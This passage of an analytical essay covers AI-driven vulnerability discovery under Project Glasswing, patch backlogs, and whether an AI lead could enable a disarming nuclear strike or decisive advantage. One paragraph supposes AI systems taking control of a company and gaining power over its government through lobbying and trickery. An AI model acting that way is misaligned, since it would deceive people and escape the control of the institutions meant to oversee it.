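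The evidence on attacks is weaker. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. This share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large firms outside China. If disclosures become 2.2 times as common and attackers exploit the same number of flaws as before, the share falls from 1.4% to about 0.6%, which can explain most of the drop. Mosk calls the fall suggestive but not established. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

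There is a case for expecting a real decline later. Before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days (flaws exploited before a fix is available) that they used between April and September. If defenders are now removing flaws that attackers would have found next year, the benefit will appear next year. Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would take time to detect.

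The study has other limits. Anthropic chose the participants, and they include some of the companies best able to use such a model. Mosk could count only flaws that firms disclosed, not those they had found but were still working on. The data also do not show whether users installed the fixes.

### The backlog

Many flaws are undisclosed. In May, Anthropic reported in its update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Anthropic said that the limit on progress had been finding flaws but was now checking, reporting and fixing them.

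Anthropic's own search of open-source software illustrates the problem. Mythos and other Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% of those reviewed. The May figures in the following table come from Openwall (2026), a site for security news and discussion.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
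|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Still unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in 164 days, or just over three a day, while the number waiting to be patched tripled. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

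The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an audit for the security company VulnCheck, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that highly. The audit also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws at the time, while its detailed ledger listed only 202.

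Still, a flaw that is minor on its own can be useful to an attacker who combines it with others. Rocky Giglio, the head of a cloud security company, made this point to Alspach (2026) in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* and said AI is already helping people link flaws this way.

Mosk's finding that fixes did not slow down is compatible with this backlog, because the finding and the backlog involve different people. A large software company can put more staff on its own code. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in one version of Firefox. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers who handle strangers' reports in their spare time. Access to the best model may also matter less than having people to act on its results. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in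 their own code.

### Fixes that nobody installs

A fix protects only those who install it, and Alspach reports that many companies take weeks or months. Suppose a developer publishes a fix on day 0, and attackers study what it changed and use AI to build a working attack by day 1. A company that installs the fix on day 30 is exposed for 29 days. If nobody outside the developer had known of the flaw, the company is exposed only because the developer published the fix. Finding flaws faster can therefore make slow users less safe for a while, even as it protects those who update quickly.

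So far, attackers do not seem to have taken much advantage of this. The number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public attack code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but the number exploited did not. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable targets. If so, this may not last, because capable AI models could give attackers much more capacity.

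Firms without access to Mythos probably got more help finding flaws than they would otherwise have had. After the launch, independent researchers who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They had apparently moved to software where they did not have to compete with Mythos, though part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

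### The excluded side

For firms such as Huawei in China and Kaspersky in Russia, Glasswing was a jump in a rival's capability. American companies had a tool that could find flaws in Chinese and Russian products, and the makers of those products could not use it to search their own code. Anthropic intended the programme for defence, but it also said publicly that it was discussing the model's offensive abilities with US officials and that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI. A security official in Beijing would have had little reason to assume that the model would be used only for defence. These firms also had almost no warning before the announcement, and by then some partners were already using the model.

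The exclusion was partial, because Chinese and Russian users of Windows, Linux or Chrome could install the same fixes as everyone else. But nobody was using Mythos to fix software that only Chinese firms maintain.

Chinese developers responded quickly with their own models. On 16 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, with weights that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it performed like the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, and described such a gap as time for defenders to prepare. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI then reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos.

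On 14 August, 129 days after the Glasswing announcement, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. Scores this close may indicate a ceiling of the kind that Pilz and colleagues describe, though the limit could be in the test rather than the skill. GLM-5.3 was still behind the American models at turning flaws into attacks.

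Z.ai also copied the idea of a head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release of the weights by two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Two weeks is much shorter than the months many companies take to install fixes. Once the weights are public, their developer can't withdraw them or stop users from removing the safeguards.

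But a model protects products only if firms use it to find and fix flaws, and there is little sign that Chinese firms used theirs this way on a similar scale. Their disclosures did not rise as those of Glasswing firms did, though they may have fixed more flaws than they published. Chinese law requires firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what anyone can share abroad, but these rules date from 2021, and Mosk found no sign that China tightened them after the launch. Much less is known about Russia, which keeps its own database of flaws and whose firms publish few in the international one.

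Leaving these firms out also makes everyone else less secure. Most of the flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploit are in routers and cameras, which criminals take over in large numbers and use to attack others. The first public evidence of an attack using these flaws typically appears 175 days after disclosure, compared with the day of disclosure for flaws in Glasswing firms' products, so defenders might have had time to fix many of them. Anthropic could hardly have given Huawei unrestricted use of Mythos without risking its use by the Chinese state. But it could have had its own staff search widely used Chinese routers for flaws and report them, as it does for open-source projects.

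### Encryption before and after deployment

In July 2026, defenders took one day to respond to a weakness that Mythos Preview had helped find in HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Digital signatures let a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Mythos, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

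An attack that halves a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work of breaking a signature from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). They could do this because nobody had deployed it, so no company had to replace a product and attackers had nothing to forge.

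Replacing a method already in use takes years or decades. In 2005 researchers led by Xiaoyun Wang showed that SHA-1, which many digital signatures relied on, was weaker than its designers had intended. The main web browsers kept accepting website certificates that used it until about 2017, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it. The move to quantum-resistant methods is also slow. NIST asked for proposals in 2016 and published the first three standards in 2024. Its draft plan from that year would still allow some use of the older methods through 2035.

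These delays come from deployment more than mathematics, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method, and many devices have the old one built into hardware that stays in service for a decade or more. A sudden attack on a method in general use would therefore leave systems exposed for a very long time. It could also expose past secret messages, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and read it once an attack exists. No such attack has occurred on the main methods in use. The RSA numbers in PostQuantum.com's title are public test problems of fewer than 900 bits, while ordinary RSA keys have at least 2,048.

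Engineers can combine two unrelated encryption methods, so that an attacker has to break both, and design products so that a software update can replace the encryption. It is cheaper still to have the best available model attack a new method before anyone adopts it. This also applies to ordinary software, and Anthropic says many Glasswing partners now use Mythos to check programs before release. Users never have to install a patch for a flaw that developers remove at that stage.

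### Ways to buy more time

Governments and companies have proposed several kinds of delay, which do not all help the same people. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this has become a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

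Thirty days is enough to test a model and warn the operators of power grids and banks, but too short for most repairs. Software developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details, and users then need time to install the fix. The officials who test a model do not fix software themselves, so their access helps defenders only if the government passes on what it learns. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not even explain how the framework operates.

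Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a different kind of wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily. Such a wait slows the next jump but doesn't stop existing capabilities from spreading. It would give outside defenders extra protection only if they could use the stronger model in the meantime. Its main benefit is time to learn what the model can do, and whether it is safe to rely on, before it speeds up research. A law would at least bind every American developer at once, though not foreign ones.

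A delay by a single company appears to do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has put off training its next large model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, but a low figure is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the six weeks and its competitors have made no matching commitment. The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's security, since stolen weights would end any head start at once.

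Holding back the public release while defenders use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is better suited to protecting software. Its value depends on how much defenders patch during the wait. At their recent pace, open-source maintainers would produce about 290 patches in 90 days, against a backlog of 4,458. Doubling that pace would clear the backlog in just under two years instead of nearly four, a far larger gain than any of the proposed waits would bring.

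More money and staff for maintainers would probably help, and so would including a patch with each vulnerability report. When Glasswing launched, Anthropic committed 25 times as much in credits for using Mythos as it donated to open-source security. That was reasonable when finding flaws was the hard part. Many partners now also use the model to write patches, and Anthropic has been discussing with other organisations how to expand the review and repair of open-source software. Someone who knows the program, often a volunteer, still has to check that each patch works and breaks nothing else.

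## Whether an AI lead could outrun every countermeasure

Much of the debate about AI and national security concerns the fear that a country or company could gain a lead that no countermeasure would ever offset. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, the power to dominate everyone else, whether or not it chose to use it. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* applies a narrower military test, which a country passes if it can disable every other country's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

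The argument usually has four steps:

1. One side gains a lead in AI.
2. The lead speeds up its weapons research.
3. It builds the new weapons before its rival can answer them.
4. The rival's nuclear deterrent fails, or the leader can safely ignore it.

All four have to hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it (an invented figure), the conclusion would have only a 24% chance of being true.

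### The size of the American lead

Pimpale, a research fellow at an American think tank, estimated in 2026 that the United States was about seven months ahead of China but said the lead could easily reverse. That estimate is at the top of AISI's range of four to seven months for the gap in hacking skill between downloadable Chinese models and the leading models.

Both figures probably describe models that outsiders can use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that the two companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. If Chinese companies release their best models sooner, the real gap is wider than the public one.

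The United States also leads in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but Huawei also makes far fewer chips than its American competitor Nvidia. American pressure keeps the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. Pimpale expects this to matter less by 2030, when both countries will probably make their own chips. Until then the United States is also vulnerable, because it gets most of its AI chips from Taiwan, and a Chinese attack on the island could cut off the supply for several years.

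Leaks narrow the gap between the leading AI developer and its rivals. When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, other American companies and China's DeepSeek soon had models that did the same. Researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. A company can also train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude.

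Pimpale nevertheless thinks that one country will probably pull ahead. Governments may start to treat AI methods as state secrets, which would slow the leaks, and a developer with better AI can use it to build the next model faster. But secrecy can also slow the developer, and Anthropic says its own security measures already slow its work.

### Could a lead of months be enough?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might suffice. The starting point was a forecast by Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years before. One of the examples is Germany in 1939 against the world of about 1910. Kokotajlo put the mismatch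 at roughly 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−points ahead ÷ 400))

A 400-point advantage gives a chance of about 91%. If 30 years was enough at the old pace, the lead needed at a faster pace is

lead needed = 30 years ÷ speed-up

which gives 3 years at ten times the pace and 0.3 years at a hundred times. By this formula, the present seven-month lead would be enough only if progress ran about 51 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution.

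The historical claim is shaky because a German army sent back to 1910 would have found little of the fuel and few of the spare parts it needed, so it would have had to win very quickly. But Kokotajlo mainly had to explain how one project could stay so far ahead, and answered that it would hide its own discoveries while using everyone else's published ones. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so Kokotajlo did not expect them to speed up as much as research. If Christiano's forecast held, Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage.

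A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a serious mistake in the argument, and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The mistake was to confuse a lead counted in hidden ideas with a lead counted in time. Suppose a project has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 10 a year, so the project is three years ahead. If everybody's research becomes ten times faster, the rival discovers 100 ideas a year and needs less than four months to catch up. The lead needed for dominance falls from 30 years to 3, but the project's lead also falls, from 3 years to 0.3, so it is still only a tenth of what the project needs.

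The result changes if each side hides everything and builds only on its own work. Suppose the leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and both double their stock every year. After two years they have 800 and 400. The gap in ideas has quadrupled, but the follower is still exactly one year behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, so that the distance between them grows while the gap in time stays the same. If the leader's lead in time stays constant while the lead needed for dominance shrinks, it will eventually be big enough, which is what the original argument required. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which helps both sides, the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

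The answer therefore depends mainly on how much of the important research happens inside one project. Kokotajlo guessed that a 30% share at the start of an acceleration lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, and still thought such an advantage was more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change. Christiano agreed that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not agree that a company could.

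Events in 2026 don't settle the question. The leading companies are keeping their strongest models to themselves, which looks like the hoarding Kokotajlo described, but the gap AISI measured in hacking skill still narrowed.

### Experiments and factories

A lead in AI speeds up only the work that AI can do. Computer engineers call the resulting limit Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not accelerated + share accelerated ÷ its speed-up)

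Suppose that AI can accelerate half the work on a new weapon and has no effect on the other half.

| Speed-up of the half that AI can do | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times |

Even if AI did half the work of a twelve-year programme instantly, the other half would still take six years. If AI could take over 90% of the work, it could speed up the programme at most tenfold, in principle cutting it to a little over a year. AI would therefore have to speed up at least 90% of the work to accelerate everything tenfold, the low end of Christiano's range.

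Experiments take up part of the remaining time, because engineers have to build a prototype, test it and wait for the result. Pimpale expects new submarines to take five to seven years at best, even if very advanced AI does almost all the design, and satellites to take at least a year or two. Mass production is the biggest uncertainty in Pimpale's analysis, because much of the knowledge it needs is tacit.

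Defenders of the argument reply that these limits can change. AI can choose better experiments, so engineers need fewer, and robots may take over more factory work. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That was a proof of concept, and packing car parts is much easier than assembling a missile.

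Pimpale (2026) predicts in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. Pimpale also points out that rocket companies spend much of their money on office work. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21% or 22%. If AI made all of this work free, the companies would still have 31% to 51% of their costs, so the saving would be a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from production wages and suppliers. Suppliers might well charge less, since a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But a tenfold reduction would still require savings at nearly every stage, including physical production.

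### A disarming strike, step by step

Nuclear weapons let a weak country set limits on a strong one. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gave the example of Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters that Russia considers vital, because any attempt carries a risk of nuclear war. To remove that limit, a country with an AI lead would have to destroy its rival's weapons before they could be used, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot them down after launch.

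Pimpale's scenario combines all three. It is set between 2032 and 2038, when either the United States or China has a significant lead in AI. The leading country attacks without warning in peacetime, when most of the other side's weapons are in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose locations the attacker knows.

**Speed.** An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which may give the victim time to fire back. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast can reach inland targets in about 10 minutes. Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response. Cyberattacks on the warning network could delay them further. This part depends least on AI, since the missiles and submarines already exist.

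**Submarines.** A few missile submarines are always at sea, and the attacker has to find them. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Satellites with lasers can detect even a stationary submarine if it is within about 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow it. Pimpale thinks AI could make this practical in two to four years, mainly by extracting faint signals from noisy data. But clouds block the lasers, a submarine moving slowly at depth leaves only a weak wake, and neither kind of satellite can detect submarines under sea ice.

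The attacker also has to find all of them. If eight submarines are at sea and it has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, then

chance of finding all eight = 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

That leaves a one-in-three chance that at least one submarine escapes, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Russia and China also keep missiles on mobile launchers, large trucks that sit in garrisons in peacetime but disperse along roads and hide in a crisis. Radar satellites can pick out vehicles of this size, and the United States plans to start launching a suitable satellite network in 2028.

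**Missile defence.** Some of the defender's missiles will probably survive an attack, so the attacker needs a way to intercept them. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at every warhead, it would have a 96% chance of hitting each one, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%, assuming that the misses are independent.

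Pimpale therefore proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles as they climb and before they release their warheads. The number is so large because most of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If 10,000 are needed to have one in reach of a launch, a submarine that fires ten missiles in quick succession requires 100,000. For comparison, about 10,000 Starlink communications satellites are in orbit today. Pimpale calculates the cost as follows:

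launch = 100,000 interceptors × 1,000 kg × $100 per kg = $10 billion

manufacture = 100,000 interceptors × $100,000 = $10 billion

The $20 billion total is small beside an American defence budget of more than $800 billion a year, but it relies on forecasts of launch and interceptor prices. Launching a kilogram now costs about $1,600, and an American estimate from 1988 for a similar interceptor is $0.88 million to $1.47 million in today's money. At those prices the system would cost roughly $250 billion to $310 billion, or 12 to 15 times as much. Pimpale also writes that a submarine usually carries 10 to 20 missiles, so a full one could require twice as many interceptors.

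Pimpale estimates that the whole project would take two to five years from the time when one side's AI lead became large enough.

### The scenario's AI and the AI of late 2026

Pimpale's assumptions about software already look too cautious. Pimpale assumes that in 2026 AI can complete tasks that take a person about an hour with 80% reliability, and that it will reach tasks of several days in the early 2030s. By December 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" may mean less than 80% of the time. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

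Pimpale also reported a common judgement that AI had deep knowledge but little creativity. That judgement is now out of date too. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

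AI has made less progress with physical tasks, as Pimpale expected. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave several of them control of a simulated humanoid robot. It reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) that the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

The software for finding submarines could therefore be ready well before the mid-2030s. The satellites and interceptors would still need factories and rockets. At 100 tonnes per launch, 100,000 interceptors would take 1,000 launches. Better AI may allow construction to start years earlier but do much less to shorten it.

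A government would also have to trust the AI. Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Launching a nuclear attack based on such a model's analysis would be reckless, though a frightened government might do it anyway.

### Hiding is easier than finding

A defender who learns of such a project can respond in ways that need little technology. Crews can drive mobile launchers under netting or into tunnels, and build dummy launchers that behave like real ones. Submarines can go deeper and slow down, and a navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Pimpale's own estimates, set side by side, show where these answers would come in time:

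| Attacker's project | Attacker's time | Defender's answer | Defender's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mobile launchers | At least 1 to 2 years for new satellites | Decoys and covered roads | Weeks to months |
| Finding submarines | 2 to 4 years | New, quieter submarines | 5 to 7 years at best |
| Shooting down surviving missiles | 3 to 5 years | More warheads, decoys, anti-satellite weapons | No estimate |

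Mobile launchers might not be exposed at all, because the defender can finish the tunnels before the attacker's satellites are in place, provided it notices them in time. But if both sides start together, a defender that relies on new submarines would be exposed for one to five years, and longer if its AI is worse than the attacker's. Until the new submarines were ready, it would have to use decoys, change its patrol areas and keep more submarines at sea. Pimpale acknowledges that experts disagree about the long run, and cites a 2025 study by Stefanick which concluded that new technology over the next 20 years would help submarines more than their hunters.

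The counter-reply is that the attacker would adapt too, and faster. If the defender covers its roads with mesh and fabric, the attacker can build satellites that detect exhaust gases leaking from these tunnels. The defender can then seal and ventilate the tunnels or run the launchers on electricity, but each round takes more of its resources. Pimpale argues that the side with better AI would get through these rounds more quickly, until the other can no longer keep up.

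An AI lead could plausibly outrun countermeasures in software. A better program for analysing sonar could go into use within days, and the defender might never learn that it existed. This is much less plausible for hardware. Cutting the design time for a new satellite from a year to a month doesn't help much if building and launching a whole network takes another two years, while the defender needs a few months to seal a tunnel.

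Winter-Levy points out that a rival may not notice a sudden improvement in how a state analyses its intelligence, but can see an ocean full of sensors or a large missile shield under construction. Pimpale suggests disguises, such as adapting Starlink satellites to pick up radar echoes, but concedes that nobody could hide the interceptors. The scenario requires the shield, so the defender would probably have years of warning. If the leader is seven months ahead in AI and construction takes three years, the follower would reach the level of AI the leader had at the start of the project with 29 months left to use it, unless the lead had widened in the meantime.

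Another countermeasure is to build more missiles, and whether it is a good one depends on cost. In an illustration from Pimpale's 2026 article, a missile costs $1 million and AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, which makes defence cheaper than attack. That compares one missile with one interceptor, but in the orbital system, each extra missile that a submarine fires from the same place requires 10,000 more interceptors. At $200,000 each, including launch, these would cost $2 billion. The country firing the missile could spend hundreds of times the illustrative $1 million on it and still spend less than its opponent. Interceptors on the ground don't have this problem, and Pimpale expects cheap ones that each carry many small "kill vehicles" to do much of the intercepting. However, they would have to tell warheads from decoys, which has long been the hard part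 of missile defence.

Finally, the attacker can test a satellite or an interceptor, but it can't rehearse the whole strike against the real target. Lalwani doubts that a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon would believe it without question, let alone act on it. An attack with a 95% chance of success would still carry a 5% chance of losing cities.

Given these objections, a clean disarming strike is unlikely in the next few years, but governments may still act dangerously because they fear one. Pimpale expects this fear to lead to larger arsenals and more reliance on launching missiles as soon as a warning comes in, which makes accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy likewise warns of dangerous "windows of vulnerability" whenever AI improves faster than states can adapt.

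### Getting around the deterrent

A country with an AI lead could gain a great deal over time without disarming its rival, by using its advantage in disputes too small to justify nuclear war. Nuclear threats are much less credible over a trade dispute or a cyberattack than over an invasion.

It could also try to win without a fight. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, would be decisive in the way nuclear weapons once were, and might allow a bloodless regime change. Whoever had it first would have a strong incentive to use it before others caught up. The mathematician John von Neumann reasoned similarly about the atomic monopoly and favoured attacking the Soviet Union. The United States didn't attack, partly because its leaders didn't want to start another war. Winter-Levy notes that technical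 superiority did not bring the United States victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

Kokotajlo is concerned instead that a company, or AI systems that had taken control of it, might gain power over its own government through lobbying, activism and trickery rather than by defeating an army. A nuclear arsenal would be no defence against that. Most of the objections above don't apply, because they concern the speed of factories and the physics of the ocean. The outcome would depend on whether institutions noticed and resisted in time, and we can learn little about that from the history of weapons.

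### Preparing, sabotaging or riding it out

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a vice president of RAND, warned a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". The example was a system so good at finding flaws in enemy networks that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike". Mitre recommended that the government track what the technology can do, experiment with military uses and possible routes to such a weapon, and plan for a Chinese breakthrough or a loss of control.

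The planning takes few resources and would shorten the response to almost any surprise. Searching for a wonder weapon is riskier, since a rival can't easily tell whether the searchers want to defend against it or use it. The search may also divert attention from tools that already work. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, expects advanced AI to arrive unevenly and urges far more effort to put existing systems to use. Project Glasswing was an effort of this kind.

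*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence by sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". According to the summary in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. States that expect this have little reason to make such a bid.

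Sabotage is technically feasible. Training a large model takes months, and its developers may struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary failure. According to unconfirmed reports, a single intern at the Chinese company ByteDance disrupted colleagues' training runs for months in 2024. But Pimpale thinks that even several kinds of cyberattack together would delay a well-protected leader by only several months, and that the attacks would have to come early, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Bombing data centres would do more damage but could start a war. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, so close to Washington that a missile aimed at one could look like an attack on the government.

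The threat also lacks a clear trigger. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and mostly out of public view. If a state waits for proof that a rival is seeking dominance, it might act too late, but if it acts on suspicion, it might attack an ordinary commercial project. Players in RAND's "Cyber Surprise" exercise faced the same uncertainty.

Nor is it obvious that the threat would keep the peace. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. With invented payoffs, it works like this:

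| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 10 for each | US 1, China 12 |
| **United States sabotages** | US 12, China 1 | 4 for each |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by choosing sabotage (12 instead of 10 if China refrains, 4 instead of 1 if it doesn't), and the same is true for China. In this single-round version, both countries therefore sabotage each other and get 4, when they could have had 10 by refraining. Deterrence is meant to make sabotage unnecessary. Repeated dealings can make cooperation easier, because each side can punish the other later, but that works badly if one side expects to win so decisively that the other will have no later chance to punish it.

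A treaty would avoid these losses, but the leader has little reason to sign one while it expects its position to improve. Pimpale suggests that the leader could put something valuable in escrow, such as older missile designs or the weights of an AI model, which would go to the other side if the leader broke the agreement. Each side would still have to check what the other was doing with its AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI, and suggests new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours a mixture of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

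Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rely more on resilience. They argue that the United States should aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they change. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a related case for putting resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy.

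Most of a rideout strategy would be useful even if nobody ever gains a decisive lead. Decoys, dispersed launchers and well-defended networks also protect against ordinary attacks, and they give a rival less reason to panic than sabotage would. But the strategy assumes there will be time to adapt. If AI began to improve itself so quickly that the leader's advantage grew every month, a country's preparations for this year's threats could stop working. This is less likely with a nuclear strike, for which the leader would need factories and launch sites, than with an attack on computer networks, where a new capability can be used the day it is ready.

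Some ways of protecting a deterrent would undermine the strategy's main aim of avoiding disaster. A government could make its missiles harder to destroy by preparing to launch them within minutes of a warning, but both superpowers had false alarms during the Cold War. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, was about a minute from telephoning the president to report hundreds of incoming missiles when he learned there were none. Keeping more submarines at sea costs more, but it lets a government wait to find out whether an attack is real.

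## Forecasting sudden jumps in AI capability

A defender who wants early warning of a jump in AI capability has to estimate how fast general capability will grow, when a particular dangerous capability will appear, and whether a rival already has it in secret. Forecasters have predicted general growth fairly well, though they have underestimated it more often than they have overestimated it. They have rarely been able to predict which capabilities would come with that growth, or when. Secret progress is the hardest to judge because outsiders can't test a rival's unreleased models, even if they can count its data centres.

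### Five points on the Epoch index

Tests of AI wear out quickly, because the best models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the number at 37. The method resembles comparing students who sat different exams. A statistical model estimates how able each AI model is and how hard each test is, using roughly this relationship:

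expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here, s is how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

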